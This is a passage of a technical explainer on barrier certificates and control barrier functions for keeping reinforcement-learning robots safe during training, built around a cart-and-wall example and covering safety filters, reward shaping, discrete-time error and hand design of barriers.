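# Barrier certificates for safe reinforcement learning during training, and the cost of designing them by hand

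## What a barrier certificate proves, and why a learning agent might need one

A barrier certificate is a function of a system's state that proves the system will never leave a certain set of states if it starts inside that set. Control theorists devised it to check machines with fixed controllers. Reinforcement learning researchers have applied it to a harder case, where the controller is still learning and must explore. Most of the work is in finding the function, since the proof itself takes only a few lines. A barrier that an engineer derives by hand for one machine rarely works for another.

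Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At every step, the agent (the program in training) observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as a robot's position and speed, and takes an *action*. The surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes it to increase the total reward over time. The agent starts without information about which actions lead to high reward, so it also has to try actions that its current policy would not pick, which is called *exploration*.

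A *training-time violation* is a visit to a forbidden state while the agent is still learning. It does no damage in a simulator, but a real robot that falls over or hits something may need expensive repairs, as Luo and Ma (2022) point out in *Learning Barrier Certificates*. Those repairs are needed even if the policy later behaves perfectly. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name drones in unknown surroundings and machines that work near people as cases where safety has to hold during training too.

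### Why costs alone are not enough

The usual way to make reinforcement learning safer is to assign a cost to forbidden states and look for the policy with the highest reward among those whose expected total cost stays under a limit. Lagrangian methods multiply the cost by a weight and subtract the result from the reward, raising the weight while the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) keeps each change to the policy small and uses data from the current policy to estimate the next policy's cost.

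Both learn about danger from costs the agent has already incurred. Suppose the agent drives a cart towards a wall, and the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The cost is 0 whether the cart stops a metre or a centimetre from the wall, so the cost data can't distinguish a reckless policy from a careful one until the first crash.

Luo and Ma report that methods of this kind needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on an inverted pendulum, a balancing task with only two state variables. Even with a safe starting policy, CPO kept producing unsafe trajectories under some random seeds until the computing budget ran out. Under others, it found a safe policy and violations became much rarer. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) review trust-region, Lagrangian and related methods in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* and conclude that none of them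 can assure safety throughout training, or even after it.

This argument is strongest when the cost stays at zero until the crash. If the feedback shows how much margin is left, an algorithm can start from a policy known to meet the constraints and take steps too small to use up the margin. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this for training on human judgments. They prove that, with high probability, every policy their method executes during training meets the constraints. In their experiments, a Lagrangian-type baseline repeatedly crossed the constraint boundary but got closer to the best achievable reward. However, their constraints apply to a policy's expected return, which is an average over many trajectories, so meeting them would not rule out a robot next to a wall crashing on a single trajectory.

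To avoid even the first crash, then, an agent must predict it, which requires knowledge of the *dynamics*, meaning which state follows from which action.

### A cart and a wall

The cart runs on a straight track. Its position $p$ is its distance from the wall in metres, its velocity $v$ is negative when it approaches the wall, and the agent picks an acceleration $a$ between −1 and 1. The safety rule is $p \ge 0$. The *allowed states* are those that satisfy this rule, at any velocity, and all others are forbidden.

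The state $p = 1$, $v = -2$ is allowed, but no action can keep the cart from hitting the wall. Braking raises the velocity by at most 1 per second, so after $t$ seconds the position is at most $1 - 2t + t^2/2$. This bound reaches zero after about 0.59 seconds, so the cart hits the wall by then, moving at 1.41 metres per second or more. Luo and Ma call a state *irrecoverable* if the rule permits it now but every course of action eventually breaks the rule. Irrecoverable states are a large part of what makes safe exploration hard, because the agent breaks the rule at the wall but made its mistake earlier, in a state that looked fine.

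The fix is to take the stopping distance into account. Full braking from speed $|v|$ takes $|v|$ seconds at an average speed of $|v|/2$, so the cart covers $v^2/2$ metres before it stops. This gives

$$h(p,v) = \begin{cases} p - v^2/2 & \text{if } v < 0,\\ p & \text{if } v \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

For an approaching cart, $h$ is the gap between cart and wall after an emergency stop. It is −1 at $(1, -2)$ and +1 at $(3, -2)$. The states with $h \ge 0$ form the *certified set*. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) use the same barrier in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, mirrored so that the vehicle drives in the positive direction, and describe it as widely known.

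For the cart, this certified set contains every allowed state except the irrecoverable ones, so no barrier could certify more. Some barriers certify fewer states. If we replace $v^2/2$ with $v^2$, the function is still a valid barrier, and braking at half strength is enough to keep the cart in the certified set. But the smaller set excludes $(3, -2)$, even though the cart could stop from there with a metre to spare, so an agent confined to this set never explores that state.

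### Three requirements and a short proof

Fix a policy. Luo and Ma ask three things of a barrier certificate $h$:

1. Every initial state has $h \ge 0$.
2. Every forbidden state has $h < 0$.
3. From any state with $h \ge 0$, the policy's action leads to a next state that again has $h \ge 0$.

The proof is by induction over time steps. The first state is certified, by requirement 1. If the state at step $t$ is certified, then so is the state at step $t+1$, by requirement 3. So every state the system visits is certified, and none of them is forbidden, by requirement 2. Control theorists call a set *forward invariant* under a policy if the system never leaves the set once inside. Requirement 3 is this property for the set of certified states, and the other two requirements ensure that the set contains the starting state and excludes the forbidden ones.

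The certificate reduces a claim about all future time to a claim about one step from each certified state, so nobody has to simulate an endless trajectory. However, requirement 3 involves the next state, so checking it takes a model of the dynamics. If that model is learned, Luo and Ma call for a *calibrated dynamics model*, which predicts a set of next states guaranteed to contain the true one, and $h$ must be non-negative on the whole predicted set.

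For the cart, $h$ is a certificate for the policy "brake fully whenever $v < 0$, otherwise do nothing". While the cart approaches the wall, $h$ changes at the rate $v(1-a)$, which is zero under full braking ($a = 1$). This is because $h$ is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop, so it stays constant during the stop itself. Under the policy "always coast" ($a = 0$), $h$ falls at the rate $|v|$ as the cart approaches the wall, so $h$ is not a certificate for that policy.

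In continuous time there is no next state, so the condition applies at the boundary of the certified set. Wherever $h = 0$, $h$ must not be decreasing. Mitio Nagumo found this condition in the 1940s. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced certificates of this type for verifying hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with switches between modes. Earlier methods had computed, exactly or approximately, the set of all states that the system could reach, whereas Prajna and Jadbabaie needed only a function that satisfies a few inequalities. The word "barrier" comes from optimisation, where it instead means a penalty term, often a logarithm of the remaining margin, that grows without limit as a search nears a constraint. Sign conventions also differ between papers. Prajna and Jadbabaie make their function positive on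 the forbidden states, and Kushwaha and Biron also put the safe states at $h \le 0$.

The boundary condition alone does not guarantee safety. If a cart without brakes rolls towards the wall at $v = -1$ and $h = p^3$, then $h$ changes at a rate of $-3p^2$. This rate is zero at the wall, so the condition holds, but the cart still rolls through. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) rule this out in *Control Barrier Functions* by assuming that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. The stopping-distance barrier meets this assumption because its $h$ always grows one for one with $p$.

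### From a fixed policy to a choice of actions

A certificate covers one policy, but a learning agent keeps changing its policy. A *control barrier function* (CBF) weakens requirement 3 so that it requires only that, at every certified state, *some* available action keeps the system certified. The stopping-distance barrier is a CBF for the cart whether the current policy brakes, coasts or accelerates, because full braking is always available, so it remains valid after every policy update. A CBF doesn't guarantee that the policy will choose a suitable action, so a safety filter has to choose one at each step.

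The obvious candidate, $h = p$, is not a CBF, because at $p = 0$ and $v = -2$, $h$ falls at a rate of 2 whatever the acceleration. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues distinguish a *candidate* from a *valid* CBF. A candidate is non-negative on the initial states and negative on the forbidden ones. A valid CBF also has, at every certified state, an action within the machine's real limits that satisfies the barrier condition.

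In continuous time that condition, which *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) sets out in full, is that some available action $a$ satisfies

$$\dot h(s, a) \ge -\alpha(h(s)).$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$, and $\alpha$ is a class-K function, meaning that it is strictly increasing and $\alpha(0) = 0$. The choice of $\alpha$ sets how fast $h$ may fall at a given distance from the boundary. An earlier definition of control barrier functions had zero on the right-hand side, and Ames and colleagues call conditions of that type stronger than necessary. Under that definition, since $\dot h = v(1-a)$, a cart moving towards the wall would have to brake at full strength even from a kilometre away. With $\alpha$, $h$ may not fall at the boundary but may fall faster the further the cart is from it.

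Most authors take $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ with a constant $\gamma > 0$, as *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) remarks. Then $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\gamma t}$, so it never gets below zero. For the cart at $v = -2$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, the condition works out like this:

| Position $p$ | $h$ | Accelerations that satisfy the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | all of them |
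| 4 | 2 | 0.5 or more |
| 2 | 0 | only full braking, 1 |

At $\gamma = 2$ the middle row would be unrestricted too, and braking would start later and end up harder.

Ames and colleagues proved that any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the certified set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuous means that the controller's action changes at a bounded rate as the state changes. This condition matters for learning because an agent that explores by adding random noise to its actions doesn't meet it. When the cart is at rest against the wall, with $p = 0$ and $v = 0$, $\dot h = 0$ whatever the acceleration, so the inequality at that one state lets the cart accelerate into the wall. A continuous controller that satisfies the inequality everywhere can't do this, because only full braking is allowed at the neighbouring boundary states.

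Reinforcement learning mostly runs in discrete steps anyway, and there the condition compares one state with the next. Squires and colleagues and *Least Restrictive Hyperplane Control Barrier Functions* (2025) both use the form

$$h(s_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\, h(s_k),$$

where $\gamma$ is now a fraction between 0 and 1, the largest share of $h$ that the system may use up in one step. At $\gamma = 1$ this is requirement 3 again, and the induction goes through for any smaller $\gamma$ as well, noise or no noise. The cart at rest against the wall is no longer a problem: accelerating towards the wall makes the next $h$ negative, and the condition excludes it.

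A barrier that is valid in continuous time can still fail in discrete time. A common simulation scheme moves the cart by its old velocity and then updates the velocity, so under full braking $h$ drops by half the square of the time step at every step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a cart that starts on the boundary at $(2, -2)$ stops after twenty steps at $p = -0.1$, inside the wall. Shorter steps shrink the error, and Squires and colleagues cite a simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. They add that short steps make it harder for the agent to learn, so they derive their barriers directly in discrete time.

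## Using a given barrier while the agent trains

Even with a valid barrier, the policy will propose actions that violate the barrier condition, especially early in training. The training program needs one rule for what the machine executes instead and another for what the learning algorithm stores as experience. Alternatively, the program can leave the actions unchanged and use the barrier only to adjust the reward, which is easier to build but does not guarantee safety.

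### Filtering each action

A *safety filter* stands between the policy and the machine and replaces each proposed action with the nearest one that meets the barrier condition. For many machines, the rate of change of $h$ is linear in the action:

$$\dot h = c(s) + g(s)\cdot a.$$

Here $c$ is the part of the change that the agent can't influence at that moment, and $g$ gives the effect of each component of the action on $h$. The filter then solves

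$$\min_a \; \|a - a_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(s) + g(s)\cdot a \ge -\alpha(h(s)),$$

where $a_{\text{prop}}$ is the proposed action. This is a *quadratic program*, meaning that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and a computer can solve one of this size within a robot's control loop.

When the cart is at $p = 1$ and $v = -1$, with $\alpha(h) = h$, the barrier value is $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. Since $\dot h = v(1-a) = -(1-a)$, the condition is $-(1-a) \ge -0.5$, or $a \ge 0.5$. If the policy proposes to coast ($a = 0$), the filter applies $a = 0.5$ instead. It leaves a proposal of $a = 0.8$ unchanged.

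With a single constraint there is no need for a solver. Write $b = -\alpha(h) - c$ for the smallest permitted value of $g \cdot a$. The solution is

$$a_{\text{safe}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{prop}} & \text{if } g\cdot a_{\text{prop}} \ge b,\\[2pt] a_{\text{prop}} + \dfrac{b - g\cdot a_{\text{prop}}}{\|g\|^2}\, g & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The correction moves the action to the nearest point on the edge of the permitted region. For a cart moving towards the wall, the corrected action is $\max(a_{\text{prop}},\, 1 - h/|v|)$, which is again 0.5. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula because training runs in 4,096 simulated environments at once, and a numerical solver at every step would slow it down.

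The formula does not account for limits on the action. This is harmless on the cart, because $1 - h/|v|$ never exceeds 1 while $h \ge 0$, but with a barrier that is only a candidate, the formula can return more braking than the machine has. A robot between two obstacles has two constraints, so it needs a solver again, and the constraints may leave no permitted action. Kushwaha and Biron list both this infeasibility and deadlock as open problems for hard filters. A robot that walks straight at a round pillar can deadlock, because the filter removes the part of its velocity that points at the pillar and leaves no sideways velocity to carry it around.

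A simpler intervention is to switch to a backup policy whenever the proposed action fails the test, as Luo and Ma's CRABS algorithm does. The cart's backup policy would be full braking, so it would replace the proposal to coast at $(1, -1)$ with an action of 1 instead of 0.5. This gives the same guarantee as the filter if the backup action always meets the barrier condition.

Replacing an unsafe action outright is a bigger correction than projecting it onto the nearest safe action, but it is not necessarily worse for learning. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) benchmarked both in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* and found that projection led to more interventions. They advise against projection, partly because of this and partly because it is complex to implement. The cart example suggests why projection intervenes more. Half a second of full braking from $(1, -1)$ leaves the cart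 at $v = -0.5$ with $h$ still at 0.5, and it may coast again. After half a second of the smallest permitted correction, coasting is still forbidden and the required braking has risen to nearly 0.6.

### The error from discrete steps

The filter computed $a = 0.5$ from the rate of change at one instant, but a digital controller holds that action for a whole step. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the cart ends the step at $p = 0.9025$ and $v = -0.95$, so $h$ has fallen to about 0.451. This is slightly below $0.5\,e^{-0.1} \approx 0.452$, the lower bound that the barrier condition guarantees in continuous time.

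A shortfall of a thousandth is harmless at $h = 0.5$, but near the boundary it can cause a crash. As the previous section showed, the continuous-time condition doesn't restrain a cart at rest. If the cart is at rest one millimetre from the wall and the policy proposes full acceleration towards it, the filter lets the action through, and one step later the cart is four millimetres inside the wall.

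Yang and colleagues bound this error for the case $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ with a constant $\alpha$. After $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$,

$$h(s_k) \ge (1 - \alpha\Delta t)^k\, h(s_0) - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha \Delta t}.$$

The first term is what the discrete-time barrier condition would give with $\gamma = \alpha\Delta t$. In the second, $\mu(\Delta t)$ is the largest error one step can introduce when the filter treats $h$ as a straight line. It shrinks faster than $\Delta t$, so the whole term vanishes as the steps get shorter. But at any fixed step length, the theorem allows $h$ to fall below zero by that amount. Yang and colleagues consider steps of up to about 0.01 seconds short enough to use the continuous-time filter directly.

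Their proof covers only a *single integrator*, a machine whose action is its velocity, and assumes that the machine stays in a bounded region. The first restriction matters for the cart. In the proof, the errors can't accumulate without limit, because the condition forces $h$ back up once it is negative. The cart has no action that raises $h$ while it approaches the wall, since even full braking only keeps $h$ constant. In the previous section's simulation, which moves the cart by its old velocity, the straight-line estimate of $h$ is off by at most 0.005 per 0.1-second step. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula would therefore limit a cart that starts on the boundary to at most 0.05 metres inside the wall, but the simulated cart ended up 0.1 metres inside it.

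One remedy is to run the filter faster than the policy. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021) suggest this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, with the policy's proposed action held fixed while the correction is recomputed at a higher rate. The other remedy is to impose the discrete condition on the predicted next state. For the cart, that state's barrier value contains $(v + a\Delta t)^2$, so the constraint is no longer linear in the action and the filter can no longer be solved as a quadratic program.

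### Which action the learner records

Reinforcement learning algorithms store experience as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. With a filter, the stored action could be either the one the policy proposed or the one the cart executed. At $(1, -1)$, these were 0 and 0.5.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes which action each kind of algorithm can store. *On-policy* algorithms, which learn only from data that the current policy produced, have to store the proposed action, together with the reward and next state that followed from the executed one. Their updates depend on how likely the policy was to pick the stored action, and the policy didn't pick the executed action, 0.5. Storing the proposed action makes the filter part of the environment, and in that environment coasting at $(1, -1)$ slows the cart down. *Off-policy* algorithms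 can learn from other policies' data, so they can store either action. Storing the executed one amounts to treating the filter as an expert whose choices the policy should learn from.

In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, storing the executed action helped when the filter projected the proposed action and hurt when it replaced that action outright. They suggest that a replacement is often so far from the proposed action that the policy would hardly ever have chosen it. They advise storing executed actions only with off-policy algorithms.

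If the proposed action is stored, the data contain no evidence that coasting near the wall is dangerous, so the policy can come to depend on the filter. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter steps in, such as $w\,\|a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{safe}}\|^2$, where $w$ is a weight. For the cart, this penalty is $0.25\,w$. The agent receives it before anything has gone wrong, and it grows with the size of the correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared correction, and experience with a correction penalty also did best in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark. In theory, an optimal policy under such a penalty never proposes an action that needs correcting, but the actual outcome depends on the weight, and training is not guaranteed to reach that optimum.

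The filter also can't keep an episode safe if it starts in an irrecoverable state, such as the cart at $(1, -2)$. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore draw random starting states until they get one where the filter can find a safe action. They tested all of this on a small quadrotor, in simulation and in flight, with a filter that plans several steps ahead and needs no explicit barrier. Training with the filter eliminated violations during training and improved the final performance of the policy and filter together. It also reduced *chattering*, the jerky motion that occurs when the filter repeatedly corrects the policy's actions.

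*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) offers a proof that the algorithm can optimise the task inside the safe set, leave safety to the filter, and still arrive at the best policy that respects the constraints. Many researchers have assumed that a filter during training must lower the reward that the final policy can reach. A particular barrier filter can still forbid useful actions. From $(1, -1)$, the cart could safely coast for half a second, then brake fully and stop exactly at the wall. The filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ forbids this manoeuvre, which would get the cart to the wall sooner than the filter allows. A steeper $\alpha$ would permit more of it.

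### When the model is partly wrong

All of these calculations need a model of the dynamics. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that can use a poor model, and describes it as the first to combine barrier-based controllers with model-free reinforcement learning. The algorithm treats the next state as the model's prediction plus an unknown remainder $d(s)$. It estimates $d$ from data with a *Gaussian process*, a regression method that returns an estimate $\mu(s)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(s)$, which is large where data are scarce.

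The filter then plans for the pessimistic end of the estimate. For a barrier of the form $h(s) = w\cdot s + q$, it requires

$$h(\hat s_{t+1}) - k\,|w|\cdot\sigma(s_t) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t) - \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the predicted next state, $|w|$ takes the absolute value of each component, and $k$ sets the confidence level ($k = 2$ for about 95%). As data come in, $\sigma$ shrinks and the filter permits more.

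The *slack* $\varepsilon$ keeps the program solvable when no action meets the condition. Its penalty is so large (Cheng and colleagues mention a weight of $10^{12}$) that the solver uses it only when it has to. If the slack is never needed, the certified set is forward invariant with the chosen probability. Otherwise, the proof covers only the larger set $h \ge -\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest slack, and that set can contain forbidden states. The proof also requires the confidence interval to hold at every state along the way, which can be much less likely than holding at any one state. If an interval held with 95% probability at each of 100 steps, independently, it would hold at all of them in fewer than 1% of runs.

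Cheng and colleagues also wanted the filter to guide the learning. If the policy proposes to drive into an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an update based on the original proposal improves the unfiltered policy, which nobody would deploy. So at each iteration they use a small neural network to approximate the sum of the earlier corrections, add it to the policy's output, and filter the result. The filter still checks every final action, so the approximation does not affect safety, but it does void their performance guarantee.

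They tested the method in two simulations with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG. In the first, the agent had to keep a pendulum within one radian of upright, using a model whose mass and length were both 40% too high. The filtered agents never left the safe range during training, while the unfiltered ones violated it severely. In a representative trial, the filter at first held the pendulum near the edge of the range, and by the last iteration it made no corrections.

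In the second simulation, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel while keeping two metres from its neighbours. Its model left out the drag on its own car and described the other drivers inaccurately. The filtered agents had no violations, even with DDPG, which never found a good policy for this task with or without the filter. Almost every unfiltered trial included collisions, even late in training. The main attraction of a filter is that safety doesn't depend on whether the learning succeeds. Safety still depends on having a valid barrier, and Cheng and colleagues name the assumption that someone supplies one as a significant limitation.

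Emam and colleagues raise three objections to this design. First, the discrete-time filter is a quadratic program only for barriers that are linear in the state, which excludes round obstacles (and the cart's stopping-distance barrier). Second, the network that imitates past corrections can be inaccurate. Third, the learning algorithm's loss functions leave out the corrections, so the algorithm treats the filter as an unexplained part of the environment that changes abruptly near danger.

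Emam and colleagues' *robust control barrier function* works in continuous time and requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in a set, which they also estimate with Gaussian processes. Suppose an unknown push can change the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 either way. At $(1, -1)$ the filter must then brake at 0.7 instead of 0.5. But on the boundary of the certified set it would need to brake at 1.2, which is more than the brakes can deliver. An engineer would therefore have to change the barrier as well as the filter, recalculating the stopping distance with a reliable braking strength of 0.8. Emam and colleagues include a slack variable for cases where no action satisfies the barrier condition, and refer to other work for barriers that respect the action limits.

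To address the other two objections, they *differentiate through the filter*. The learning algorithm computes how the executed action changes with the proposed one, and uses this derivative to update the policy based on what the machine did. Training takes longer because each update involves batches of quadratic programs, but the computation needed at run time stays the same. They report that the method kept the agent safe and improved learning in their experiments.

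This derivative is zero whenever the filter overrides the cart's policy, because the executed action is then $1 - h/|v|$ whatever the policy proposed. With several action components, the derivative keeps only the directions along the edge of the permitted region. The policy therefore learns to perform well with the filter in place, but this part of the update does not train it to propose safe actions.

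A filter also checks only one step ahead. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead checks the barrier condition along whole plans of 25 or 40 steps. Its method, PECTS, samples many action sequences, simulates them with learned models of the dynamics, replaces the parts that violate the condition with safe ones from other samples, and executes the first action of the best plan. After five failed attempts to find a safe plan, it maximises only the safety margin. PECTS learns its barrier from sensor data, so nobody has to supply one.

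The trained PECTS policies were safe in every test episode, across three simulated vehicles and two tasks. A similar planner that replaced the barrier with a learned safety classifier and a large penalty was equally safe in five of the six vehicle-task combinations, so much of the benefit may come from planning ahead. Kaypak and colleagues don't count violations during training, but they report that the planner sometimes found no safe plan early in training.

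### Adding the barrier to the reward

The training program can also use the barrier only in the reward, subtracting a penalty whenever the proposed action breaks the barrier condition. The machine executes the action anyway. The learning algorithm gets this signal much earlier than it would get a penalty for crashing. At $(1, -1)$, coasting is already penalized, although the wall is still a metre away. But the agent can still choose unsafe actions if they earn enough reward, and it has to make unsafe moves to receive the penalty, so this method doesn't guarantee safety during or after training.

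Yang and colleagues combine this with the filter. Their method, CBF-RL, filters every action during training and adds the term

$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(g\cdot a_{\text{prop}} - b,\; 0) + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a_{\text{prop}} - a_{\text{safe}}\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

to the reward, where $\sigma$ is now a constant that sets how quickly the penalty grows. The first part measures how far the proposal misses the barrier condition, and the second how much the filter had to change it. Both are zero for a safe proposal. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the cart's proposal to coast at $(1, -1)$ scores $-0.5$ on the first part and about $-0.63$ on the second. The weight on this term can be very large. In their navigation task it was 100, against a penalty of 1 for a collision.

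Yang and colleagues want to remove the filter after training because it is hard to run on a real humanoid robot, which has little computing power to spare and only noisy estimates of its own position. The filter is easier to run in simulation, where the exact state is available. They claim that a policy trained with both parts *internalises* the safety constraint, meaning that it outputs safe actions without the filter.

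### Whether the filter can come off after training

To test the claim, they trained four policies to steer a point robot past obstacles to a goal: one with the filter, one with the reward term, one with both, and one with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the robot succeeded.

| Used in training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
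| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

In the second row, a policy that trained with a safety filter and then ran without it did worse than a policy that had never had any protection. During training, the filter had replaced the policy's unsafe actions with safe ones, and nothing had penalised the policy for proposing the unsafe ones.

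The reward term prevents this, and it seems to account for most of the benefit of training with both the filter and the reward term. With the filter off, the policy trained with both beat the one trained with the reward term alone by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the noise for 1,000 environments. The gap was wider when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, at 91.7% against 87.6%. The filter helped more clearly during training, when both policies that used it avoided violations and learned faster. The best policy still did about six points worse with the filter off.

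The navigation task is also an easy one for barriers. The point robot is a single integrator, so it can stop instantly and has no irrecoverable states. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, calls such systems *passively safe* because they stay safe when they do nothing. In his simulations with fixed obstacles, even a crude rule that the next position must be collision-free prevented every crash for such a robot. The discrete-time theorem also doesn't quite cover the task, because it assumes a smooth barrier. The barrier here is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, which has a kink wherever two of them are equally near.

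For the harder hardware tests, Yang and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in simulation and then ran it without a filter. They wrote one barrier for the distance between the robot and an obstacle, modelled as a cylinder, and another for the distance between the swinging foot and the next stair riser. The robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It climbed stairs indoors and outdoors using its internal sensors instead of vision. On steps 0.3 metres high, the robot succeeded when trained with CBF-RL but caught its feet on the riser and stumbled when trained without it.

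These runs show that the behaviour carries over from simulation to a real robot. Yang and colleagues give no success rates for the hardware, so the runs provide little evidence of how often it fails. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for foot clearance and penalised force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not be solely responsible for the result. Both barriers are based on simplified motion, either of the body across the floor or of one foot, so they do not certify that the whole robot will keep its balance.

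Kim tested the reward term in a more crowded setting, where the robot, again a single integrator, had to get through 10 to 20 moving obstacles. He trained one policy with an ordinary reward and another with an added barrier term modelled on CBF-RL's, and ran each with and without a filter. The collisions over 500 test episodes with 20 obstacles were as follows.

| Reward in training | Filter off in the test | Filter on in the test |
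|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 (19.4%) | 54 (10.8%) |
| With barrier term | 78 (15.6%) | 49 (9.8%) |

The barrier term helped, but adding a filter to the ordinary policy helped more. Kim calls the reward-shaped policy *safety-informed* rather than safe because training discouraged unsafe actions but nothing blocks them at run time. His study only partly replicates CBF-RL, because he added the reward term but did not filter actions during training. In Yang and colleagues' own test, though, the training filter made little difference to the final policy unless there were disturbances.

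So "internalised" fairly describes what the policy tends to do, but this is much weaker than the guarantee a barrier provides. Without the filter, the robot runs a fixed policy, and $h$ is a certificate for that policy only if the policy's action keeps the system certified from *every* certified state. The policy failed in 73 of the 1,000 environments, a success rate of 92.7%. Keeping the guarantee without the filter requires verifying the trained policy itself, which neither the reward term nor the training filter does.

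Keeping the filter didn't prevent every collision in Kim's crowd experiment either, where the better policy still collided in 49 episodes. He points to the constraints from several obstacles, which can conflict when the robot's speed is limited, and to errors from discrete steps. Moving obstacles also make this harder, because $h$ can fall while the robot stands still. Designing the barrier then requires assuming how fast the obstacles move, and the robot must be fast enough to get out of their way.

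## Designing a barrier by hand, and what it costs

The filters in the previous section need a valid barrier, and usually an engineer must supply it. The engineer writes the safety rule as a function of the measured state, models the dynamics, chooses $h$, differentiates it until the action appears, and decides how fast $h$ may fall. The engineer must then prove that the machine always has an action that meets the condition, first for each constraint and then for all of them together. A mistake can leave the filter with no solution, make the machine far too cautious, or lead to a violation long after the tests looked fine.

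### From a safety rule to a candidate

The rule has to become a number that the machine can compute from its sensors. For the cart, this is the distance $p$. For a mobile robot, engineers often draw one circle around the robot and another around each obstacle, and require that the circles don't overlap. Xu and Alrifaee (2025), in *High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, do this with

$$h = (x - x_{\text{obs}})^2 + (y - y_{\text{obs}})^2 - (r + r_{\text{obs}})^2,$$

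where $r$ and $r_{\text{obs}}$ are the two radii. They square the distance to make $h$ easier to differentiate. Circles are simple but cautious. A robot two metres long and half a metre wide needs a circle more than two metres across, so the filter would stop it from driving straight through a one-metre doorway.

Errors in the dynamics model tend to become apparent late. Suppose the engineer assumes a braking strength of 1, but worn brakes deliver only 0.8. At $(2, -2)$ the stopping-distance barrier gives $h = 0$, so the state counts as certified, and the filter applies full braking. The cart needs 2.5 metres to stop but has only 2, so it hits the wall at 0.89 metres per second.

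The easiest choice of $h$ is the safety rule itself, which for the cart means $h = p$. This is only a candidate barrier, because the set $p \ge 0$ includes irrecoverable states. Kim observes that when a hand-designed candidate fails the barrier condition, the intended set is often too large because it includes such states.

### When the action is missing from the derivative

With $h = p$, the barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\gamma h$ becomes $v \ge -\gamma p$, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter has nothing to adjust. With $\gamma = 1$, a cart at $(1, -0.9)$ meets the condition whatever its acceleration, so the filter lets it accelerate towards the wall at full strength. About a twentieth of a second later the condition fails, and no action can restore it at that moment.

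The *relative degree* of $h$ is the number of times the engineer must differentiate $h$ with respect to time before the action appears. It is two for $h = p$, since $\dot h = v$ and $\ddot h = a$. It is six when a motor pushes the first of three masses joined in a row by springs and the safety rule limits the position of the third.

Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such cases with a *high-order control barrier function*. They build a chain of functions, with one rate function for each level:

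$$\psi_0 = h, \qquad \psi_1 = \dot\psi_0 + \alpha_1(\psi_0), \qquad \psi_2 = \dot\psi_1 + \alpha_2(\psi_1), \quad \ldots$$

The chain ends at the level $m$ where the action appears, and the filter enforces $\psi_m \ge 0$. This keeps $\psi_{m-1}$ from falling below zero, which in turn keeps $\psi_{m-2}$ from falling below zero, and so on down to $h$. The certified set consists of the states where $\psi_0, \ldots, \psi_{m-1}$ are all non-negative, so the machine must start in this set. Xiao and Belta point out that no choice of rate functions can bring some starting states into the set. For the cart, one such state is $p = 0$ with $v < 0$.

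The relative degree can also differ from state to state. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a two-variable model fitted to quadrotor data, with an ellipse as the certified set. Along one line through the ellipse, the action drops out of $\dot h$. Every action then satisfies the barrier condition, so the filter executes whatever the policy proposes. Near the line, the condition still permits very large actions. In the paper's simulation, the filtered system left the ellipse even though the filter ran 1,000 times a second.

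The stopping-distance barrier has the same weakness when the cart is at rest.

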